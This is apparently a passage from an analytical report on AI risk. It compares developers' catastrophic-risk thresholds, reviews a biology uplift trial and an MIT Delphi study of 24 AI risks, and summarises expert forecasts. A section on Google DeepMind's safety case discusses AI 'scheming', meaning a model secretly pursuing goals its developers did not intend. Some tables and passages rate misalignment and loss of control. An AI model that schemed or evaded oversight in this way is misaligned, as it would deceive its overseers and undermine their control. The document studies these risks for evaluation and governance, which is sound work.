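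| Framework | CBRN | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation | How bad the harm must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological only | No | Yes, as misaligned AI | No | For new weapons, consequences at least comparable to COVID-19's |
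| OpenAI, April 2025 | Chemical and biological | Yes | Partly, through self-improvement | No | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes, as misalignment | Yes | "Severe harm", without numbers |

The severity levels are far apart. COVID-19, which Anthropic uses as its yardstick, has killed at least 7 million people, by the World Health Organization's count of confirmed deaths. That is more than a thousand times the "thousands" in OpenAI's definition and falls in the second-highest level of Wisakanto and colleagues' scale. Anthropic also says that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for threats such as human extinction or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with California's threshold of 50 deaths in separate documents.

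Unlike the intolerable-risk limits discussed earlier, Anthropic's thresholds do not commit the company to a maximum level of risk. At the lower biology threshold, it promises specific protections, such as classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), controlled access for trusted users and security for the model itself. It also recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its models do not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promises the protections whatever its competitors do, but does not commit unconditionally to following the recommendation. Anthropic has a legitimate concern that if one careful company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

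### The harms without thresholds

None of the three companies' frameworks has a threshold for discrimination, job losses, ordinary fraud or psychological dependence. Anthropic says it cares about other risks but handles them through its usage rules and its research on social effects, to keep its framework focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. OpenAI tracked persuasion in an earlier version of its framework and moved it to its usage rules in 2025.

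The EU Code gives developers more scope to consider social harms. In METR's template, a developer also reviews risks such as concentrated power, threats to economic security and limits on free expression. The developer selects some of these for full assessment if they come from the model's advanced capabilities and could do significant damage at scale. It has considerable discretion over which to select, but it must assess the four risks the Code names.

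Thresholds are hard to set for gradual harms, but leaving those harms out affects which bad results have consequences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that in long conversations the model handled biological weapons better than Claude Opus 5 did, but handled surveillance and influence operations worse. The policy has no threshold for either of those two areas, so the decline could not trigger it, and Anthropic released the model.

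### A safety case that did not define severe harm

Google DeepMind argued in a 2025 safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by "scheming", which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic understanding of its own situation, and that tests suggested Gemini lacked at least one of them.

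Six outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised the clear argument and the company's decision to publish its tests, but they could not find a definition of "severe harm". In another paper, the company had described severe harm as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and said that society, not Google DeepMind, should decide whether a given harm is severe.

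The company has a point, since few people would want an AI developer to decide how many deaths are acceptable. But it could state which harms its argument covers without deciding that they are the right ones. An engineer can show that a bridge will hold 40 tonnes and let the authorities decide whether 40 tonnes is enough. The reviewers argue that until society agrees on a definition, the company must provide one, because nobody can check a safety claim about an undefined harm. Their own definition for the review was a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

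The reviewers argue that severe harm does not require stealth, but whether their examples support this depends on the threshold for severity. They cite the CrowdStrike outage, an ordinary mistake that cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone, and a faulty update at the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after sending out millions of erroneous orders in 45 minutes. The outage meets their $1 billion threshold, but Knight Capital's loss is less than half that amount. Neither comes close to OpenAI's standard of hundreds of billions of dollars, so under that standard neither example would refute the claim that severe harm requires stealth.

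### A trial with 153 novices

Most biology tests score a model's answers to questions. Models do well on these tests, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that models have surpassed PhD-level experts on some measures of biological and chemical misuse. But a good answer may not help someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Measuring uplift, the improvement AI gives over ordinary tools, requires comparing people who have a model with people who don't.

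*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked independently in a real laboratory on tasks that stood in for parts of the work of making a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology requests, so these safeguards could not hide an effect.

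The main measure was whether participants completed a core set of three tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, but so few people succeeded that this estimate is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

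Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. In a companion study, experts and superforecasters (generalists with proven forecasting records) predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Both predictions were much too high, so the forecasters underestimated how hard the work was. But the ratio of the two predictions, 2.25, is inside the trial's confidence interval, so the trial cannot determine whether they were also wrong about how much AI would help.

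Other results suggest a small benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. A statistical model that combined the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than their planned analysis. The models probably helped a little and probably did not help enormously.

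Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, and those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups found YouTube more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching. Heavier use of AI did not predict success in the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this.

The trial's results apply only to the models available that summer. Participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it, so most of the work relied on older systems. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. Later models are more capable, and people are getting better at using them. The trial also didn't require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project.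 Real attackers would face those obstacles, but they might also have expert colleagues, more time or specialised software.

### What Anthropic found in 2026

A year later, Anthropic was treating its models as past the lower biology threshold. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 puts the model in CB-1, the category for known weapons, but not in CB-2, the category for new ones. Anthropic and Hong and colleagues asked different questions, so this classification does not mean that Anthropic found the effect that Hong and colleagues did not.

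The trial tested whether AI helped. Developers often ask instead whether the data rule out that it helped, as several did before adding the 2025 safeguards that Bengio and colleagues describe. The range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes both no benefit and a benefit large enough to worry about, so the data neither show that AI helped nor rule it out. A scientist would report no significant effect, but a cautious company would still add safeguards. Opus 5.5's classification is therefore a good reason for precautions, but it does not show how many more novices could make a weapon with the model.

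The higher threshold concerns experts, so it requires a different kind of test. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from an exercise in which specialist teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on demanding scientific problems. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

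Those figures suggest a large time saving, but they are opinions, and the trial's participants changed their minds about AI's usefulness over the weeks. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model often cited research that was only superficially relevant and mistook small variations on existing work for new ideas. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging novelty and which technical details mattered. It also concluded that the model had not crossed the higher threshold.

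Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants Anthropic to specify what result would have changed it. Each model improves a little on the last, and he doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in advance. Anthropic's definition does count small gains that add up over several models, because it compares what a team could do with the new model to what it could do with the best models of 2023. However, in May 2026, Anthropic (2026) reworded the threshold itself "to better track the threat model of concern". The change may have been an improvement, but a company that writes the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results has a conflict of interest at every stage.

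Applying a numerical threshold still requires judgement. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling in the pace of AI progress. METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that its new model had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected. The judgement is difficult partly because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress, a distinction Anthropic makes in its policy.

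### Safeguards can change after the test

Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. The results of a capability test on the underlying model therefore apply to both products, even though their chances of misuse differ.

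Safeguards also block legitimate work, which puts pressure on companies to relax them. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. The company continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could also help weapons makers. If most of the blocked requests were harmless, the change had little effect on safety. Confirming this would require knowing how many dangerous requests now get through, which the number of blocks doesn't measure.

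For *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio regularly sends models 542 prompts written by experts, some hazardous and some harmless, and records which ones the models answer. Between early October and early November 2026, most models' scores hardly changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. A system card describes a model's safeguards at launch, but they may become stricter, looser or better targeted within months.

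### Cyberattacks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no cyber threshold, although the best-documented national security harm involving the company's models is a cyber-espionage campaign. In practice, Anthropic does restrict hacking. In its June 2026 announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, it warned that Fable 5's cyber abilities could cause serious damage without safeguards. The company therefore sent queries on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Its safeguards across all topics were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, sometimes by harmless requests. A small group of defenders and infrastructure providers received Mythos 5 with some of the restrictions removed.

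By September, Claude Opus 5.5, part of a less restricted product line, matched or exceeded Claude Mythos 5.1 in every cyber evaluation that Anthropic reported, though the company saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop new offensive techniques. With the extra safeguards switched off, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared it with. It was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work. Anthropic responded by temporarily making its safeguards more cautious than usual, accepting more false alarms. Without a formal threshold, the company can still act on a worrying test result, but outsiders have no published standard for judging its decision.

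Cyber tests probably predict real ability better than written biology tests do. A simulated company network runs much the same software as a real one, and a model can attack it without any physical work, whereas a novice with a good biological protocol still has to make it work in a lab. But a simulation may lack staff who notice the intruder, backups that limit the damage, or a forgotten, unpatched machine.

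### From ability to damage

All these tests measure ability under set conditions. They do not measure whether anyone wants to attack, whether an attacker can get the model and the materials, or how much damage would follow. In an invented example, ten groups try to build a weapon over a decade, and each has a 5% chance of success without AI, so the expected number of successes is 0.5. If AI makes each group 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the expected number rises to 0.71. If AI also makes the project look easy enough that 20 groups try, it rises to 1.42. Half of that total comes from the additional groups, an effect that no trial with a fixed number of recruits can measure.

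These tests help estimate whether someone could make a weapon, but not how many people it would kill. One success might kill three people or three million, depending on the weapon, how far it spreads and how quickly doctors recognise it. A model that helps twice as many people make a crude poison could do less damage than one that helps a single expert team make a transmissible virus. Anthropic therefore separates novices from experts and specifies the scale of harm for new weapons, but that scale comes from an assumption about what such weapons could do, not from the tests.

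Evidence about intent has to come from actual use. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (September 2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". This doesn't establish whether they wanted a weapon, because much of the same work is also useful in medicine. If they did, the case would be especially relevant to the higher threshold, because the trial with novices provides the least evidence about trained scientists.

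## How 272 experts ranked 24 risks

Capability tests cover only a few dangers, and incident records cover only harms that have already happened, so researchers have to rely on judgement to compare a biological attack with mass unemployment. In June 2026 Saeri and colleagues, a team led from MIT, published a Delphi study, a survey run in rounds where experts see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. The 272 experts rated the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository on the five-level severity scale derived from CSET's categories.

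### Recruitment and rounds

To qualify, a person needed at least two years of relevant work, such as at an AI laboratory, a government AI agency or a think tank, or at least three substantial research contributions. The team emailed people from a database it had compiled, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and put a self-nomination form online. It invited 826 people through the first two routes, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. It could not track response rates for the other two routes.

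The experts came from 37 countries, but 79% were in Europe or North America and only two gave their region as Africa. Universities employed 45% of them, while nine worked at frontier AI companies and twelve in government. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed the design, but Saeri and colleagues say it did not influence the analysis.

Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, on average about eight of the 24. Lack of transparency had the most raters (163) and environmental harm had the fewest (34). For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five severity levels to show how likely they thought each level of harm was by 2030. They did this once for each of two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments keep their existing practices and add no new safeguards for AI. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they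 make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November, the experts saw charts of the group's answers, anonymous comments and AI-generated summaries of those comments, and could change their ratings. One expert raised the scores for competition between AI developers after reading others' comments and deciding that many severe scenarios began with companies cutting corners on safety. The form already contained each person's previous answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) finished all three rounds.

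The experts still disagreed about severity at the end. Most expected the typical outcome to be around "substantial", the middle level, but they differed sharply on how many points to give the catastrophic level. They disagreed most about risks with no historical record, such as AI systems pursuing their own goals.

### Five risks, almost level

The table lists the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows each risk's mean severity if no catastrophe happened.

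| Risk | Raters | Mean severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Mean severity without a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 3.08 |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 3.19 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 3.09 |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 3.13 |
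| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 3.21 |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether a person or an AI uses them. "Competitive dynamics" is the pressure on companies and states to release unsafe systems in order to win a race. "False information" covers falsehoods that AI spreads unintentionally, because deliberate disinformation is a separate risk.

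The top five risks by mean severity are nearly tied, with only 0.05 points between first and fifth. Their chances of catastrophe differ more, but the intervals all overlap. These intervals come from recalculating the average many times on random resamples of the experts' answers. They show how much the result might change with another panel recruited in the same way, but not how wrong such panels might be.

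A difference between two risks can be real even when their intervals overlap. If the groups of raters were independent, the 8.7-point gap between dangerous capabilities and false information would be about 2.6 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), so it probably isn't due to chance. The 4.9-point gap between dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics would be only 1.4 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance, and the half-point gap between dangerous capabilities and weapons is too small to distinguish from chance.

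False information is in the top five because of its non-catastrophic outcomes. If the catastrophic level were excluded, it would rank first and dangerous capabilities would rank last. Ranked only by chance of catastrophe, false information is eighth at best, behind the other four risks in the table and three from outside the published top five: AI misalignment and environmental harm, both at about 17%, and governance failure, at about 14%.

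MIT FutureTech's interactive chart *Severity × Likelihood* plots mean severity against the chance of at least substantial harm, which it labels "tail probability". That label can mislead readers, because substantial harm starts at one death or $1 million, and the "tail" therefore includes a single fatal accident.

### Is a 10% chance intolerable?

The study's most quoted result is that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues write that such a chance would be intolerable under many risk-governance frameworks, and they cite American dam safety guidelines. The press release from MIT's Sloan business school describes the risks as "far above standard tolerability thresholds".

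A footnote in the paper describes 10% as a reference level for comparing the risks, with the caveat that the percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Dam engineers can inspect the concrete and study the river's past floods before estimating the chance of failure, but the panel had no comparable evidence for most of its 24 risks. The comparison with a dam is still somewhat persuasive, because even if a 20% estimate were ten times too high, the chance of catastrophe in five years would be 2%, which few regulators would accept from a dam. Peter Slattery, a co-author, made a more modest claim to Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*: "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen."

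### What practical safeguards might change

The experts expected pragmatic mitigations to reduce the mean severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points. They also expected the chance of catastrophe to fall, but much more for some risks than for others. In the table below, the figures for environmental harm under business as usual and for false information with mitigations come from the trade publication PPC Land.

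| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigations | Approximate cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 45% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 45% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 40% |
| AI misalignment | 17% | 9% | 45% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 30% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 60% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% | 45% |

Five risks stayed above 10%: the three at 12%, power centralisation at 11%, and inequality and unemployment, also at 11%. The intervals for these five are so wide that a risk at 11% is hard to distinguish from misalignment at 9%.

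Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the larger cuts. The experts may have thought some risks were easier to reduce, safeguards may already have been on the way, or the risks with the highest chances may have had more room to fall. The third reason cannot explain all the differences, because misalignment, environmental harm and competitive dynamics all started at about 17% but ended at 9%, 12% and 7%.

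The large cut for competitive dynamics is surprising, since a race discourages companies from taking precautions. One expert thought the industry could ease the race between companies fairly easily, for example by forming a jointly owned insurance company that developers used to police one another, but was less sure about rivalry between countries. Another expert expected nobody to tackle environmental harm in the current political climate.

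The team deliberately left the scenario's policies and budget unspecified, because a figure such as a percentage of GDP might have anchored experts' answers without meaning much to them. Some experts may therefore have imagined strict regulation and others a few voluntary tests. One objected to the term "cost-effective", arguing that AI developers shouldn't economise on safety because the nuclear industry doesn't. Another noticed that their estimate had moved by about five percentage points between the scenarios and wondered how many people were just subtracting a round number. The team also didn't ask which safeguards would work, so the results don't show which ones a government should fund.

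### Who is most exposed

The experts also rated how vulnerable 14 economic sectors and seven groups of people and organisations were to each risk. The most vulnerable sectors were information (which includes publishing, broadcasting and telecommunications), national security and finance. The information sector was most exposed to disinformation and loss of privacy, national security to weapons and dangerous capabilities, and finance to fraud and failures of AI systems. Health care scored 4 out of 5 for vulnerability to loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI.

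"National security" here means the armed forces as a sector of the economy, which is narrower than its meaning in the four categories of harm. The rest of government falls under public administration. Other sectors combine very different organisations. Hotels and restaurants had low ratings, but their sector also includes religious bodies and charities. One expert objected to this, citing a 2022 cyberattack on the Red Cross that exposed the data of more than 515,000 vulnerable people.

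Among the seven groups, the experts rated AI users and "affected stakeholders", the people subject to an AI system's decisions, as the most vulnerable, with median scores of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. They rated companies that supply computing power and data as the least vulnerable, usually with a score of 2. They assigned responsibility for addressing the risks mainly to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues see an incentive problem in this split, because a developer that slows down to improve safety bears the full burden while the public gets most of the benefit.

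Some experts did not accept this division of responsibility. One compared regulators to judges, who hold criminals responsible for crimes but are not responsible for those crimes. Another argued that a knife maker held liable for stabbings would sell blunt knives. More data would not settle these disputes, since they are about who ought to act.

Experts agreed most at the top of the vulnerability scale. They reached consensus on 81% of the group-risk pairs with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Some of that gap may come from the consensus rule, which required more than 60% of raters to choose the median score and 90% to be within one point of it. A median of 5, the highest score, means that at least half of the raters chose 5, whereas a median of 3 can occur even if hardly anyone chose 3.

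### What worried them most

A separate question asked all 272 experts to choose up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most over the next five years. These were the most common choices:

- weapons and cyberattacks, 26.8%
- power centralisation, 23.5%
- disinformation and influence at scale, 22.1%
- loss of consensus reality (people no longer sharing a common set of facts), 21.6%
- dangerous capabilities, 21.6%

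Just over a quarter of the panel picked the leading risk, only about twice the 12.5% expected if everyone had picked three risks at random.

Three of these five were also in the top five for severity. Competitive dynamics and false information dropped out, and two other risks to public debate replaced them. Overreliance and unsafe use, where people trust AI too much or become dependent on it, ranked 8th as a concern but 20th for severity, the biggest mismatch that Saeri and colleagues mention.

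The paper suggests that the experts may have picked prominent risks from outside their own fields, or that they cared about harms the severity scale does not capture well. The second explanation fits overreliance. One expert who chose it described a slow loss of judgement in medicine, education and government that would be very hard to reverse. None of the scale's ten columns measures lost judgement, so a rater could record this harm only through its consequences, such as deaths or financial losses. Overreliance may therefore have ranked low in severity mainly because the scale does not measure this harm directly.

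### Specialists rating their own fields

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are probably more worried than other experts, and that specialists may have chosen to study a danger because it seemed serious. They also acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, though for larger disasters. Saeri and colleagues defend their use of specialists by arguing that generalists would struggle to tell 24 technical risks apart.

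Consulting specialists is reasonable, but it does not make the ranking reliable. If every specialist exaggerated by the same factor, the percentages would be too high and the order would stay the same. Suppose instead that two risks each had a true 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and specialists in one field put it at 20% while those in the other put it at 10%. The first risk would look twice as dangerous as the second. Because a different group rated each risk, nobody can tell how much of the ranking comes from differences between the groups.

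The question about top concerns avoids part of this problem because everyone chose from the same full list. Weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and dangerous capabilities ranked high on both questions, so their positions do not depend entirely on specialists in those risks. The panel still includes only people who agreed to take part.

### One disaster under several headings

Suppose a company rushes out a model to beat a rival and skips safety tests that no law requires. Terrorists use the model to make a pathogen, and two million people die. This would count as a catastrophe under four risk categories: weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and governance failure.

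The paper is inconsistent about such overlaps. According to its supplement, the team chose this list of risks partly because its categories were designed to be mutually exclusive. According to a footnote in the main text, however, weapons and dangerous capabilities overlap, and an AI system that helps make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. The "weapons" category is meant to require a person who deliberately uses AI to do harm, while dangerous capabilities can also cause harm by accident or through a misaligned system.

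Competitive dynamics and governance failure are also hard to score because they do damage only by making other harms more likely. Slattery described competition to Burnham as "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, reasoning that it leads to racing and unsafe releases, while another gave lack of transparency a low score, reasoning that its consequences belonged under other headings. Both approaches are reasonable, but an average of the resulting scores is hard to interpret.

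The overlaps are one reason why nobody should add the 24 probabilities together. Eighteen chances of at least 10% come to at least 180%, which is impossible for a probability. Even a smaller sum would be misleading. If one person held the panel's views on the top five risks, the chance of at least one catastrophe among them would depend on how the risks were related:

| How the five risks are related | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
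|---|---|
| They overlap as much as possible, so any catastrophe counts under dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| They are independent | 63% |
| No two can happen in the same five years | 89.9% |

The figures can simply be added only in the last case, which is the least realistic because the same model or the same race could contribute to several disasters. Saeri and colleagues warn against adding them. They did not ask anyone for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated. The 24 figures also come from 24 different groups, so their total would not be any one person's opinion.

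### Losses that already count as catastrophic

The severity scale's designers admit that its anchors are unequal, and some experts' comments show how much this could matter. The original version set the threshold for a financial catastrophe at $10 billion. After six people tested the survey before its launch, the team raised the threshold to $100 billion because some existing losses exceeded the lower figure.

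Several experts thought the new threshold for a catastrophe was still too low. Spread over five years, $100 billion is $20 billion a year, and one expert wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than that. Another made the same claim about AI-enabled scams. If they are right, losses that continue at the present rate will count as a catastrophe.

A few such answers can raise an average considerably. Suppose one expert in ten gives a risk a 100% chance of catastrophe because losses have already passed the threshold, and the other nine give it 10%. The mean is then 19%, close to the study's highest figures, while the median is 10%. The team has published its data, so other researchers can check how much the results depend on a minority of experts.

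Another objection was that the scale could rate unemployment as catastrophic even if society as a whole was flourishing, because it counts losses without subtracting gains. The expert who raised this gave the example of a million software engineers who each earned $100,000 and were out of work for a year. Together they would lose $100 billion, which is enough to be catastrophic on this scale.

The study also doesn't settle what the world with AI should be compared with. According to MIT FutureTech, experts were asked how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a given risk. One expert illustrated the problem with a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it in certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants, and some die. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance would not cover. The expert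 asked whether AI tools with this kind of flaw should be blamed for all the resulting deaths or only for those that the alternative would have prevented.

In a comment on the announcement by Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, Vasco Grilo similarly asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered every source of risk instead of AI alone. If not, AI may not have increased the danger and may only be associated with it because AI is built into everything. This objection is strongest for risks that existed long before AI, such as inequality and environmental damage. One panel member wrote that the environmental risk was already severe without AI. The objection is weaker for misalignment, which cannot exist without AI. To answer it, the team would have to ask for probabilities with and without AI and compare them.

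In response to criticism of the scale, Saeri and colleagues say that comparing ten kinds of harm involves difficult judgements, and that agreeing on better anchors would take a separate Delphi study. They also suggest that people may find sudden disasters easier to picture than gradual ones, which would raise the ratings for security risks relative to social ones.

### Missing victims and newer models

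The scale has no column for harm to animals or to AI systems themselves. This was especially awkward for AI welfare, one of the 24 risks. The instructions were to adapt the column for human rights, which many experts found hard. The scale's five levels also end at human catastrophe, so it could not capture one expert's view. This expert put the chance that the risk amounts to nothing at more than 99.999%, but added that if AI systems could suffer, the suffering might far exceed that of all factory farming.

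Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts and warn readers not to take its low ratings as a sign that it is unimportant. But they still include it when they report that all 24 risks have more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, even with mitigations, a claim that is more reliable for the other 23 risks.

The experts also gave their final ratings in November 2025, before any of the 2026 models were released. One expert called it a conservative forecast that by 2030 AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a human engineer 40 to 80 hours. Since the survey closed, Anthropic has placed its newer models past its lower biology threshold, and AI has sharply increased the number of flaws that defenders find in some critical software. The first change might raise the panel's estimates for weapons and the second might lower those for cyberattacks, so the net effect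 on the ranking is hard to guess. The team proposes repeating the survey to see how expert opinion changes as AI improves.

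## What forecasters predict and what surveys say people fear

The Delphi panel rated broad categories of risk, so experts who disagreed may have pictured different events. Forecasting researchers try to avoid this by defining an event precisely enough that anyone can later check whether it happened. Pollsters more often ask people what worries them, sometimes letting them answer in their own words. Forecasts and polls can look contradictory, especially on whether AI experts take the worst harms seriously.

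### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project that regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The experts include scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents the results of the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

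The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, and a 25% chance that it will come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly a 31% chance of such an event by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

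Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They mentioned deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often. AI company leaders worry most about biological weapons, but a power failure or a faulty signalling system could kill 50 people, and either could happen much more easily than a pandemic.

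These forecasts are hard to reconcile with the Delphi study, whose raters gave weapons and cyberattacks alone a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The study's threshold for deaths was a million, yet LEAP's experts gave a lower chance, over a slightly longer period, to any AI event that kills 50. Part of the difference comes from the questions, since the Delphi experts could also count damage to rights or democracy and losses that build up over years. The Delphi figure is also a mean, while LEAP reports medians. Even so, it would be surprising if both panels were well calibrated.

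LEAP also asked about a far larger disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Experts answered for two scenarios. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the experts' median forecasts:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
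|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 10% applies only if progress is rapid, and neither row is an overall forecast. Someone who gave rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress a 75% chance would arrive at an overall figure of 4% by 2100. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel thought that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before the death toll reached a tenth of humanity.

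In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Some forecasters thought AI was becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. They might count a nuclear war that began with a faulty AI warning as an AI catastrophe, while others would attribute it to nuclear weapons.

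The cybercrime forecasts are easier to check. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. Six more years at that rate would take them to roughly $87 billion. For 2031 the median expert predicted $46 billion with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, and so expects growth to slow even if AI improves rapidly. The panel still gave a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in the rapid case. The FBI's figures cover all cyber-enabled crime, so only the $24 billion gap between the two scenarios reflects what the experts expect faster AI to add.

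Forecasters also considered democratic backsliding. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, currently classes two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert and superforecaster expected about the same number in 2040. In a scenario with rapid AI progress, however, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight (the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy and Canada) will have become authoritarian by then. That is about five times the chance they gave, in the same scenario, to AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050. The loss of democracies therefore ranks above mass death by likelihood but below it by number of deaths.

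### The 2022 tournament

The institute had asked about AI catastrophes before, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people, about half superforecasters and half experts in various fields, made forecasts alone and then in teams. They could win prizes for explaining their reasoning well. Rose Hadshar summarised the AI results in a post written with the institute. The medians below use the tournament's definitions of catastrophe (over 10% of humanity dead) and extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left).

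| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

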